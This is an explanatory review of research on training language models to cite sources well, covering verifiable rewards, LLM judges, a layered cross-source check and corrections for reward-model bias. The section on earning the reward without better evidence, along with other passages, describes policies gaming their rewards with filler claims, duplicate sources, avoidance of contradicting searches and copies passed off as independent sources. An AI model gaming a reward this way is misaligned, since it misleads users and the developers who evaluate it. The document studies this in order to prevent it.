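If developers already know the correct answer to a question, they can reward only the citations attached to that answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) call their version Ground-GRPO in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*. A statement that contains a known correct answer earns 0.5. It earns another 0.5 if an entailment checker judges its citation correct and loses 0.5 if the checker judges it wrong. Replacing a wrong citation with a correct one therefore adds a full point, twice the reward for the correct answer alone.

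Sim and colleagues trained models in two stages, first on 300 questions that the supplied documents could answer, then on 3,000 questions, half of which the documents could not answer. The second stage added a reward for refusing when the evidence was missing. They measured the results with Trust-Score, an average of answer correctness, appropriate refusal and citation quality. Trust-Score rose by an average of 11.5 points in reasoning models and 7.0 points in ordinary instruction-tuned models. Citation quality alone rose by about 11 points in the reasoning models and 16 points in the instruction-tuned ones.

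Sometimes citations improved while answers got worse. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B lost 11 points of correctness on one dataset, and its Trust-Score there fell too. Sim and colleagues also applied the method to models that had already learned from GPT-4's cited answers. Citation quality rose by a further 2.4 points on average, but correctness fell by 6.2. Correctness fell most on questions that require a list. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward led the models to give only one or two safe items. They also note that their scoring requires an exact match, so an answer can be marked wrong because of a small difference in formatting.

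Questions that need several steps allow a more detailed check. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on questions that link a series of facts. For example, someone might ask who directed the film whose soundtrack was George Harrison's first solo album. A language model first breaks the question into separate facts: the album, the film it accompanied and the film's director. An LLM judge then checks three things:

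- the response names everything the fact refers to, such as the album and the film;
- the pages that the response cites support the fact;
- the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts.

The share of facts that pass all three checks goes into the reward:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share of facts passed / best share in the group).

Here "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the group is all the responses the agent sampled for the same question. If a correct response passes six of ten facts and the best response in its group passes eight, its reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however well it cites its sources. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded wrong answers for their citations too, the agents became less accurate on all four test sets.

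The study compared two agents that started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same questions. One was rewarded only for correct answers, while the other's reward also took citations into account. On a set of hard questions with about ten facts each, the 30-billion-parameter agent supported 6.2 facts with cited pages before reinforcement learning. This fell to 5.3 with the answer-only reward and rose to 6.6 with the citation-aware reward. With the longer of two limits on how much text an agent could process, the citation-aware agents were also more accurate than the answer-only ones, by an average of 8.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 6.0 points for the larger one.

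This is the best evidence in these studies that changing the reward changes how well a model supports its claims. However, the measure of support closely follows the reward, so a habit that fools the judge would raise both. The judge also checks each fact against all the cited pages together, so swapping the citations for the sentences about the director and the album would not change the reward.

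### A judge that does its own research

A judge can look for evidence itself instead of reading the cited pages. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge that receives a question and two long answers, decides what to look up, reads the results, then names the better answer and explains its choice. Developers can use it to select the best of several answers or to filter training data.

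To train a judge, Hu and colleagues created more than 27,000 pairs of answers without human labels. For each pair, a language model wrote a question based on a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document counts as the better one. The judge earns a reward for choosing it, plus a bonus if it also used suitable tools.

On new pairs from Wikipedia, scientific papers and medicine, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the intended answer 91% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which had search tools but no training on such pairs, scored 63%. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the same data but without tools scored 68%. Tools or training alone therefore gave much lower accuracy than the two combined.

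The small model's 28-point lead over much stronger ones at checking facts is still surprising. It may have learned to search well, but it may also have learned to recognize answers written from a document by clues such as more specific names and figures. Its lead was much smaller on two established benchmarks, where it averaged 78.5% and the best competing judge averaged 78.1%. Inserting errors into the answers written from the document would show whether the model relies on the evidence or on these clues.

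Even a perfect version would measure whether the evidence the judge finds supports a claim, rather than whether the cited page does. The judge could learn from another source that Harrison was 25 when his album came out and never open the page that the answer cites. An answer that cited the review, which doesn't mention his age, might then score as well as one that cited the encyclopedia entry.

### Independent and conflicting sources

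In their study of search agents, Zhao and colleagues look beyond single citations to whether the sources behind a claim are independent and how the answer treats disagreement among them. Their system, Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG), takes the question, all the retrieved documents and the answer as input and processes them in up to six layers.

1. Does the main claim cite a retrieved document on the same subject?
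2. Do at least two cited sources support the claim?
3. Do those sources draw on at least two independent origins? Two news sites that reprint the same press release share one origin.
4. Do the documents disagree about the claim and, if so, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. If the documents agree, does the answer avoid overstating or understating them? If they disagree, does it explain which source takes which position?
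6. If they disagree, does the answer weigh them sensibly, for instance by their authority and date?

The answer's label is the number of the first layer it fails, or 7 if it passes every layer that applies. The sixth layer doesn't apply when the documents agree. For training, the reward is (label − 1)/6.

This scale rewards corroboration more than simple support. Suppose an answer about Harrison's age has one citation. If it cites the encyclopedia entry, it passes the first layer but fails the second because it has only one source, so its label is 2. If it cites the album review instead, the label is still 2, because the first layer requires only that the document be on the same subject. The support effect is therefore zero for an answer with a single citation and appears only once there is a second source. If a biography based on separate research also establishes his age, citing it alongside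 the encyclopedia entry can raise the label to 7, while citing the review as the second source leaves it at 2.

Zhao and colleagues applied the scale to 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had already passed an automatic correctness check.

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation (layer 1) | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one supporting source (layer 2) | 4 | 1.6% |
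| Several sources with one origin (layer 3) | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict missed (layer 4) | 32 | 12.5% |
| Failed layer 5 or 6 | 27 | 10.5% |
| Passed every layer | 85 | 33.2% |

In total, 43.8% of the answers failed by the third layer. Most of these cited several sources that supported the main claim but repeated one another, so the figure is not the share of answers with unsupported claims. It shows that checking correctness misses weak corroboration, and so would a reward that only tested whether each cited page supports its claim. The questions are mainly Chinese and come from one service, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere.

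Ordinary answers rarely reach the later layers, which leaves few examples for training a judge. Zhao and colleagues therefore built examples from real questions and search results. They added documents where necessary, such as a conflicting report, and rewrote the answers to fail or pass at a chosen layer. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and stray web text found 90% of the added documents with no false alarms, so a model could have predicted the label without comparing any sources. The rule found none after Zhao and colleagues matched the added documents to the style of their neighbours, placed them at random and added the same number of documents to every example.

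The resulting test set, CSEG-Bench, contains 1,160 examples. One language model checked that each example followed its intended path through the layers. Two other models then tried to reproduce the whole path, and human experts decided which examples to keep. Both of these models reproduced the path for 692 of the final examples, and only one did for the other 468.

Zhao and colleagues used separate examples to train Qwen3-4B as a judge of the six layers. They call it a reward model, although it writes out its reasoning and learns from labels instead of preference comparisons. Before training, it gave the correct label for 38% of CSEG-Bench. Training on a larger model's written judgments raised this to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 83.9%. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better, at 83.3%. The smaller model was very good at checking whether an answer explained which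 source took which position. It was weakest at deciding whether an answer overstated or understated sources that agreed, which is the layer closest to an ordinary check of support.

### What the policy learned

Zhao and colleagues then used this model as the only reward for a policy based on Qwen3-8B. They kept the search results fixed, so the policy could change only how it used them. After 200 training steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same six layers to grade answers to 512 questions. The mean label had risen from 2.83 to 4.19.

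| Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |

The largest change is at label 1. Before training, 36% of answers had no valid citation for their main claim, compared with 4% afterwards. Among answers with a valid citation, the mean label rose from 3.88 to 4.32. If only the share of answers with a valid citation had changed, the overall mean would have reached about 3.77, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement corresponds to the policy learning to attach a relevant citation at all.

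The remaining third reflects better use of sources. Among answers that reached the third layer, the share that failed it because their sources had a common origin fell from 43% before training to 35% afterwards. This improvement is real but much smaller than the rise in the mean label. The number of answers with this fault rose from 123 to 172 because many more answers reached the third layer.

A more accurate reward model also produced a better policy. When Zhao and colleagues trained against a less accurate version, which scored 73.5% on CSEG-Bench, the policy still improved, but fewer of its answers reached the top three labels than with the more accurate model. They tried only one starting policy, and they don't claim that its answers became more correct, since neither the reward nor the evaluation measured correctness.

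### What checking costs

A reward model that reads sources has to run on every answer the policy samples. The 200-step run produced about 102,000 answers and needed roughly 300,000 calls to the reward model, which occupied one of the run's five eight-chip machines. On CSEG-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 2,105 tokens per judgment. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is 80 times its size, was 2.8 points more accurate but averaged 13,437 tokens per judgment. At those rates, grading the whole run would take about 220 million tokens with the small model and 1.4 billion with the large one.

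The small model has to be trained first, and its reinforcement learning took about 29 hours on 32 chips, or some 930 chip-hours. Zhu and colleagues used an existing model as their judge and 750 chip-hours for the agent's reinforcement learning. The chips were of different types, so the comparison is rough, but training a custom judge can take as much compute as training the agent it scores. A custom judge makes more sense if developers can use it for many training runs.

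Zhu and colleagues put the full cost of their project at about $1,700, against at least $30,000 for *DR Tulu*. They attribute the difference mainly to better rubrics, which let training finish in 140 steps instead of 1,900. The citation rewards don't explain the difference, because they are similar in both projects.

### Earning the reward without better evidence

A policy can raise its average score by adding claims that are easy to support. Suppose a report makes four claims that need a source and supports two of them. Its average F1 under Zhu and colleagues' formula is 0.5. If the policy adds six true but irrelevant claims, such as "Harrison played the guitar", and cites a good source for each, the average rises to 0.8 even though the report still contains the two unsupported claims.

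Uncited filler that requires no source gets full marks for recall and precision, so "The next section turns to his later career" scores as well on both as a carefully sourced finding. The rubric gives such sentences no credit, but it doesn't directly penalise them.

Zhang and colleagues observed a related form of exploitation in training. When they removed the requirement that facts connect to the final answer, agents learned to find people or things that satisfied single facts in the question but had nothing to do with their answers. Accuracy fell on all four test sets, from 50% to 44% on one of them. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages per response, because an agent could otherwise collect support by citing a huge number.

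The best protection against filler is to decide in advance which claims count. Sim and colleagues count only statements that contain a known answer, and Zhang and colleagues count only facts that the question implies. Neither method transfers easily to open-ended questions, which have no preset list of claims to count. Zhao and colleagues have their judge pick out the main claims in each answer, which works for open-ended questions but leaves minor claims unchecked.

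A response can also gain credit by citing copies of the same source. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, five copies of one press release count as five different citations and slightly increase the layout score. The third layer of CSEG is designed to catch such duplicates.

Selective evidence is harder to detect. A judge that reads only the cited passages can't detect that the agent found a contradictory page and left it out. CSEG's fourth layer can, because the judge receives all the retrieved documents. But Zhao and colleagues kept the search results fixed during training. An agent that chose its own searches might learn to avoid queries likely to turn up disagreement, so the judge would receive no contradictory documents to compare with the answer.

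Every automatic checker also makes mistakes, and optimizing against one favours the bad citations it misses. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with a human reviewer on 164 facts and found that it was right about 95% of them. The facts came from just ten responses, all by an agent that had not yet trained against the judge. Repeating the human review after training would show whether the agent had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

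Zhao and colleagues designed a test for undeserved rewards based on what the documents can support. If all the support for a claim in the search results has one origin, an honest answer can get a label of at most 3, which they call the *honest ceiling*. A higher label means that either the judge made a mistake or the policy has learned to pass off copies as independent sources. Comparing the number of answers above the ceiling before and after training would show whether the reward had encouraged the deception.

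They describe the test but publish no result. The result matters because the share of answers with a label of 4 or more doubled in training, from 31% to 62%, while the documents stayed the same. A share of 62% is not implausible in itself. Of the 256 sampled Yuanbao answers, 56% cited at least two independent origins, so at least 56% of the sets of search results contained them. But those answers were to different questions, and without the count of answers above the ceiling, we can't tell how much of the increase is genuine.

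## Changing the preference data or correcting the score

Developers can also try to repair an ordinary reward model by helping judges assess citations, adding training pairs in which the answer with citations loses, or subtracting the unwanted credit for citations from the final score. These measures can shrink the presence effect. The support effect is harder to raise because the reward model has to receive the source text and learn from judgments about the sources.

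### Better comparisons

Many projects let raters decide what makes an answer better. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may then judge citations by quick rules of thumb. They suggest writing guidelines on citation quality, building tools that show the key passages of a source, and giving LLM judges access to the cited documents. They did not measure the effect of any of these changes.

Showing the passage beside the answer saves raters the effort of finding it. Suppose this lets them know whether the source supports the claim in 50% of pairs instead of 10%. In the simple model of checking rates, the support effect then rises from 0.20 to 1.10, and the presence effect falls from 0.34 to −0.73. Both changes depend on the reward model receiving the passages too.

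Raters can also judge whether the evidence supports a claim separately from which answer they prefer overall. DeepMind's GopherCite combined such ratings with visible quotations, so its good results don't show how much each contributed.

Instructions alone may do little to correct bias in LLM judges. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence warning their four judges about length bias, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same. They did not try a similar warning about citations.

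Search tools can make a larger difference. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that first decides whether a tool would help. For factual text, it splits each answer into single facts, rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, and searches the web for evidence. A language model then uses the results to choose the better answer.

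They tested it on pairs of long factual answers, after inserting errors into one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the unaltered answer 63% of the time, and the search tool raised this to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, which asks the judge to write its own answer first, GPT-4o reached 78% without the tool and 80% with it. A better prompt alone therefore achieved most of the gain. Human annotators averaged 77% when they didn't call a tie.

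The tool can confirm a claim without checking whether the cited source supports it, as can the judge in *OPENREWARD*, which also does its own research. Developers could adapt the method to check each fact against the cited page instead of the open web, but Findeis and colleagues did not test this. They also measured only the judge's choices, not the effect of training a reward model on them.

### Worse answers with a false authority

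Zhou and colleagues, who created JudgeBiasBench, also trained reward models to resist the biases it tests. They started with ordinary preference comparisons and had GPT-4o write extra losing answers to the same prompts. Each contains a subtle error and emphasises a misleading feature, such as a sign of authority. They then had GPT-4o check that the original winner was still better, and removed the 12% of new examples that failed.

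The training loss compares the winner with all the losing answers at once:

loss = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ))].

Here s₊ is the winner's score, s₋ is the original loser's score, the sᵢ are the scores of the added answers, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. With a single loser and τ = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Training pushes a losing answer's score down harder the higher that score is. If the original loser scores 1.0 and an added answer with a false citation scores 1.6, training pushes the added answer's score down about 3.3 times (e^1.2) as hard as the original loser's.

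The table compares this method with standard training, in which the loss only requires the winner to lead by a set margin. All figures are percentages. In the rewritten pairs, JudgeBiasBench adds a misleading feature, usually to the worse answer.

| Base model | Training | Flip rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, rewritten pairs | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
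| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bias-aware | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bias-aware | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 72.4 |

The flip rate fell by about two-thirds, and average accuracy on the general benchmarks hardly changed, although accuracy on JudgeBench fell by 2.6 points for Qwen and 4.0 for Llama. The new data reduced the flip rate more than the new loss did. For Qwen, adding the biased answers under the standard loss cut the rate to 14.4%, while the new loss without them cut it only to 30.4%. Using four biased answers for every ordinary rejected answer lowered the flip rate slightly further, from 12.2% to 11.3%, but also lowered accuracy on all four general benchmarks.

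Zhou and colleagues give only combined flip rates for the trained models, so the improvement on authority is unknown. The authority examples in the training data were also imperfect. Two PhD students checked 15 of them and found that 12 contained the intended cue and 14 kept the right winner.

The bias-aware models may have learned to treat the misleading features as signs of a bad answer. They did 5.0 and 6.5 points better on the rewritten pairs, whereas a model that ignored the features should do about equally well on both sets of pairs. GPT-4o added the features only to losing answers in the training data, which makes this side effect more likely. A reward model trained this way might mark down every citation, including those that support their claims. Rewriting may also have made some pairs easier, so a direct test would add the features to the better answers.

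To teach a reward model about support, developers could instead use three kinds of pairs with the same wording and the source text in the input:

- an answer with a supporting citation beats the same answer with an irrelevant one;
- an answer with no citation beats the same answer with an irrelevant one;
- an answer with a supporting citation beats the same answer with none.

A model that rewards every citation gets the second kind of pair wrong, and one that penalises every citation gets the third kind wrong. A model that ignores the sources can't do better than chance on the first kind. Zhou and colleagues did not train on such pairs, so this extension of their method is untested.

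### Comparisons that count for less

Liu and colleagues add no new losing answers in *DynaCF*. They reduce the weight of comparisons that the reward model seems to be getting right for superficial reasons. Simple rules produce plainer versions of each winning answer by removing formatting, repetition or confident phrases. The reward model scores these versions during training, and the comparison receives the weight

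w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the winner's lead, plus a penalty if a plainer version loses. If removing the formatting cuts the lead from 1.0 to 0.4, then s is 0.6 and the comparison counts for 0.4 of its usual weight.

The method helped most on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy on these rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% with the smaller model and from 72.2% to 74.2% with the larger. Training took about 12% more compute.

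Liu and colleagues had to keep updating the weights during training. When they calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy fell to 66.4%, below that of standard training. Using the plainer versions as additional training pairs also gave worse results than using them only to set the weights.

They did not change citations, and doing so could backfire. If raters preferred an answer because its citation supported the claim, deleting the citation should reduce that answer's lead. The formula would treat the reduction as a sign of superficial scoring and give the comparison less weight, so training would lose some of its best evidence about support. Deleting only citations that a checker has found do not support the claim would be safer, though this too is untested.

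### Subtracting the credit for citations

Developers can also correct a finished reward model. If φ(x, y) is the number of citations in an answer and g is the credit that the model gives for each one, the corrected score is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y).

In the illustrative scores for Harrison's age, g is 0.6.

| Version | Original score | Number of citations | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
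| No citation | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Irrelevant source | 1.6 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Supporting source | 1.7 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Contradicting source | 1.6 | 1 | 1.0 |

The correction reduces the presence effect from 0.6 to 0 but leaves the support effect at 0.1. Answers with supporting and irrelevant sources have the same number of citations, so the correction subtracts 0.6 from both. Subtracting any other feature that doesn't depend on the content of the source would also leave the support effect unchanged.

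Developers would have to estimate g, and they could easily subtract too much. Suppose they compare cited and uncited answers that are otherwise alike, and 77% of the citations support their claims. The average credit for a citation is then 0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 0.6, or about 0.68. Subtracting this would leave a presence effect of −0.08.

The optimization formula determines the effect on a policy. In this example, β = 0.1 and the starting model gives no citation 90% of the time, an unsupported citation 9% of the time and a supporting citation 1% of the time.

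| Reward | No citation | Unsupported citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 75% | 23% |
| Corrected | 88% | 9% | 3% |

The correction removes most unsupported citations only because it removes most citations overall. About 23% of citations support their claims under both rewards, because that share depends on the support effect and the starting model.

### A length penalty with side effects

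Removing the reward for one feature can also make a policy rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and demonstrate it with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the Skywork-Reward-V2 score minus λ points for every 100 tokens in the answer, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
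| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right and wrong answers by confidence (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative. The policy became more confident even as its accuracy on open-ended questions fell. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and its sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

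One likely reason is that a policy can shorten its answers by dropping qualifications. Reward models already tend to favour confident answers, but the experiment doesn't show that greater confidence caused the errors. The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowers the score by 8 points, while in JudgeBiasBench the same reward model scored the better answer an average of 9.15 points higher. A milder penalty might do less harm.

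Nobody appears to have run this experiment with citations. If a correction removed the reward for citations, a policy might learn to produce other signs of research, such as exact figures or appeals to unnamed experts. Readers would find these harder to check than a bad citation, which at least leads to a page.

### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, such as a reward-model benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can't always reveal what the correction will do in training. They distinguish four main outcomes:

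- successful mitigation, in which answers improve and no other irrelevant feature changes;
- contaminated success, in which answers improve but another irrelevant feature changes;
- substitution, in which another irrelevant feature changes and answers don't improve;
- overcorrection, in which answers get worse without such a change.

The proof constructs four starting models that lead to the four outcomes, while keeping the test answers, the reward model, the correction, the true reward, the list of features and β the same. Every measurement on the test answers is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of each answer. The proof uses a simplified setting with linear rewards and normally distributed features. It shows that passing such a test can't guarantee success, but it doesn't show that these tests are usually misleading.

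An invented example shows why the starting model matters. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 for a citation and 0.5 for a phrase such as "experts agree", no answer contains both, and developers subtract the 0.6. The table shows the best policy at β = 0.1 for two starting models that both give a citation in 10% of their answers.

| Share of answers with "experts agree" | Starting model | Original reward | Corrected reward |
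|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01% | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Model B | 10% | 27% | 94% |

The correction mostly brings back plain answers with model A, but with model B it replaces citations with vague appeals to experts. A benchmark of fixed answers would give the corrected reward model the same result in both cases.

Tests of length corrections can be misleading in practice. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length. Across all answers in one dataset, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. Training depends on comparisons within a prompt, so the overall figure did not reveal the overcorrection.

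### Testing the newly trained policy

A second theorem gives conditions under which a test can distinguish the four outcomes. The tester needs answers from the best policy under the original reward and the best policy under the corrected one. The tester must also know the true reward and which features are irrelevant, and the features must not duplicate one another. Comparing the two policies' averages then identifies the outcome. The result covers only the listed features, and averages can miss a change that makes some answers more confident and others less.

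For practical use, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short reinforcement-learning run or best-of-N selection with the corrected reward, using at least two starting models of different origins. Testers should report changes in answer quality and, at a minimum, in length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report how the correction changed the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to show that its method worked.

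In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) come closer with a method that edits only the final layer of a reward model. For each of seven features, including length, confidence and sycophancy, they find a direction in the model's internal representation that varies with the feature and reduce the final layer's weight along it. Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 67.0% to 73.9% on the JudgeBiasBench tests for superficial features, which include authority. Liu, Miao and colleagues don't report a separate result for authority, and citations are not among the seven features.

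They also trained two policies against one of the edited models. Compared with training against the original, the share of needlessly long answers fell from 74% to 58% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 55% for Llama-3.2-3B. An LLM judge rated answer quality slightly higher for Qwen and unchanged for Llama. They also had the judge check for unsupported confidence, the kind of change that the length penalty produced, but did not publish those results.

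Testers of a correction aimed at citations would also need to measure how many citations the new policy gives, what share of them support their claims, and how often the policy makes doubtful claims without a source. Counting only bad citations could mislead them, because a correction can also remove most of the good ones.
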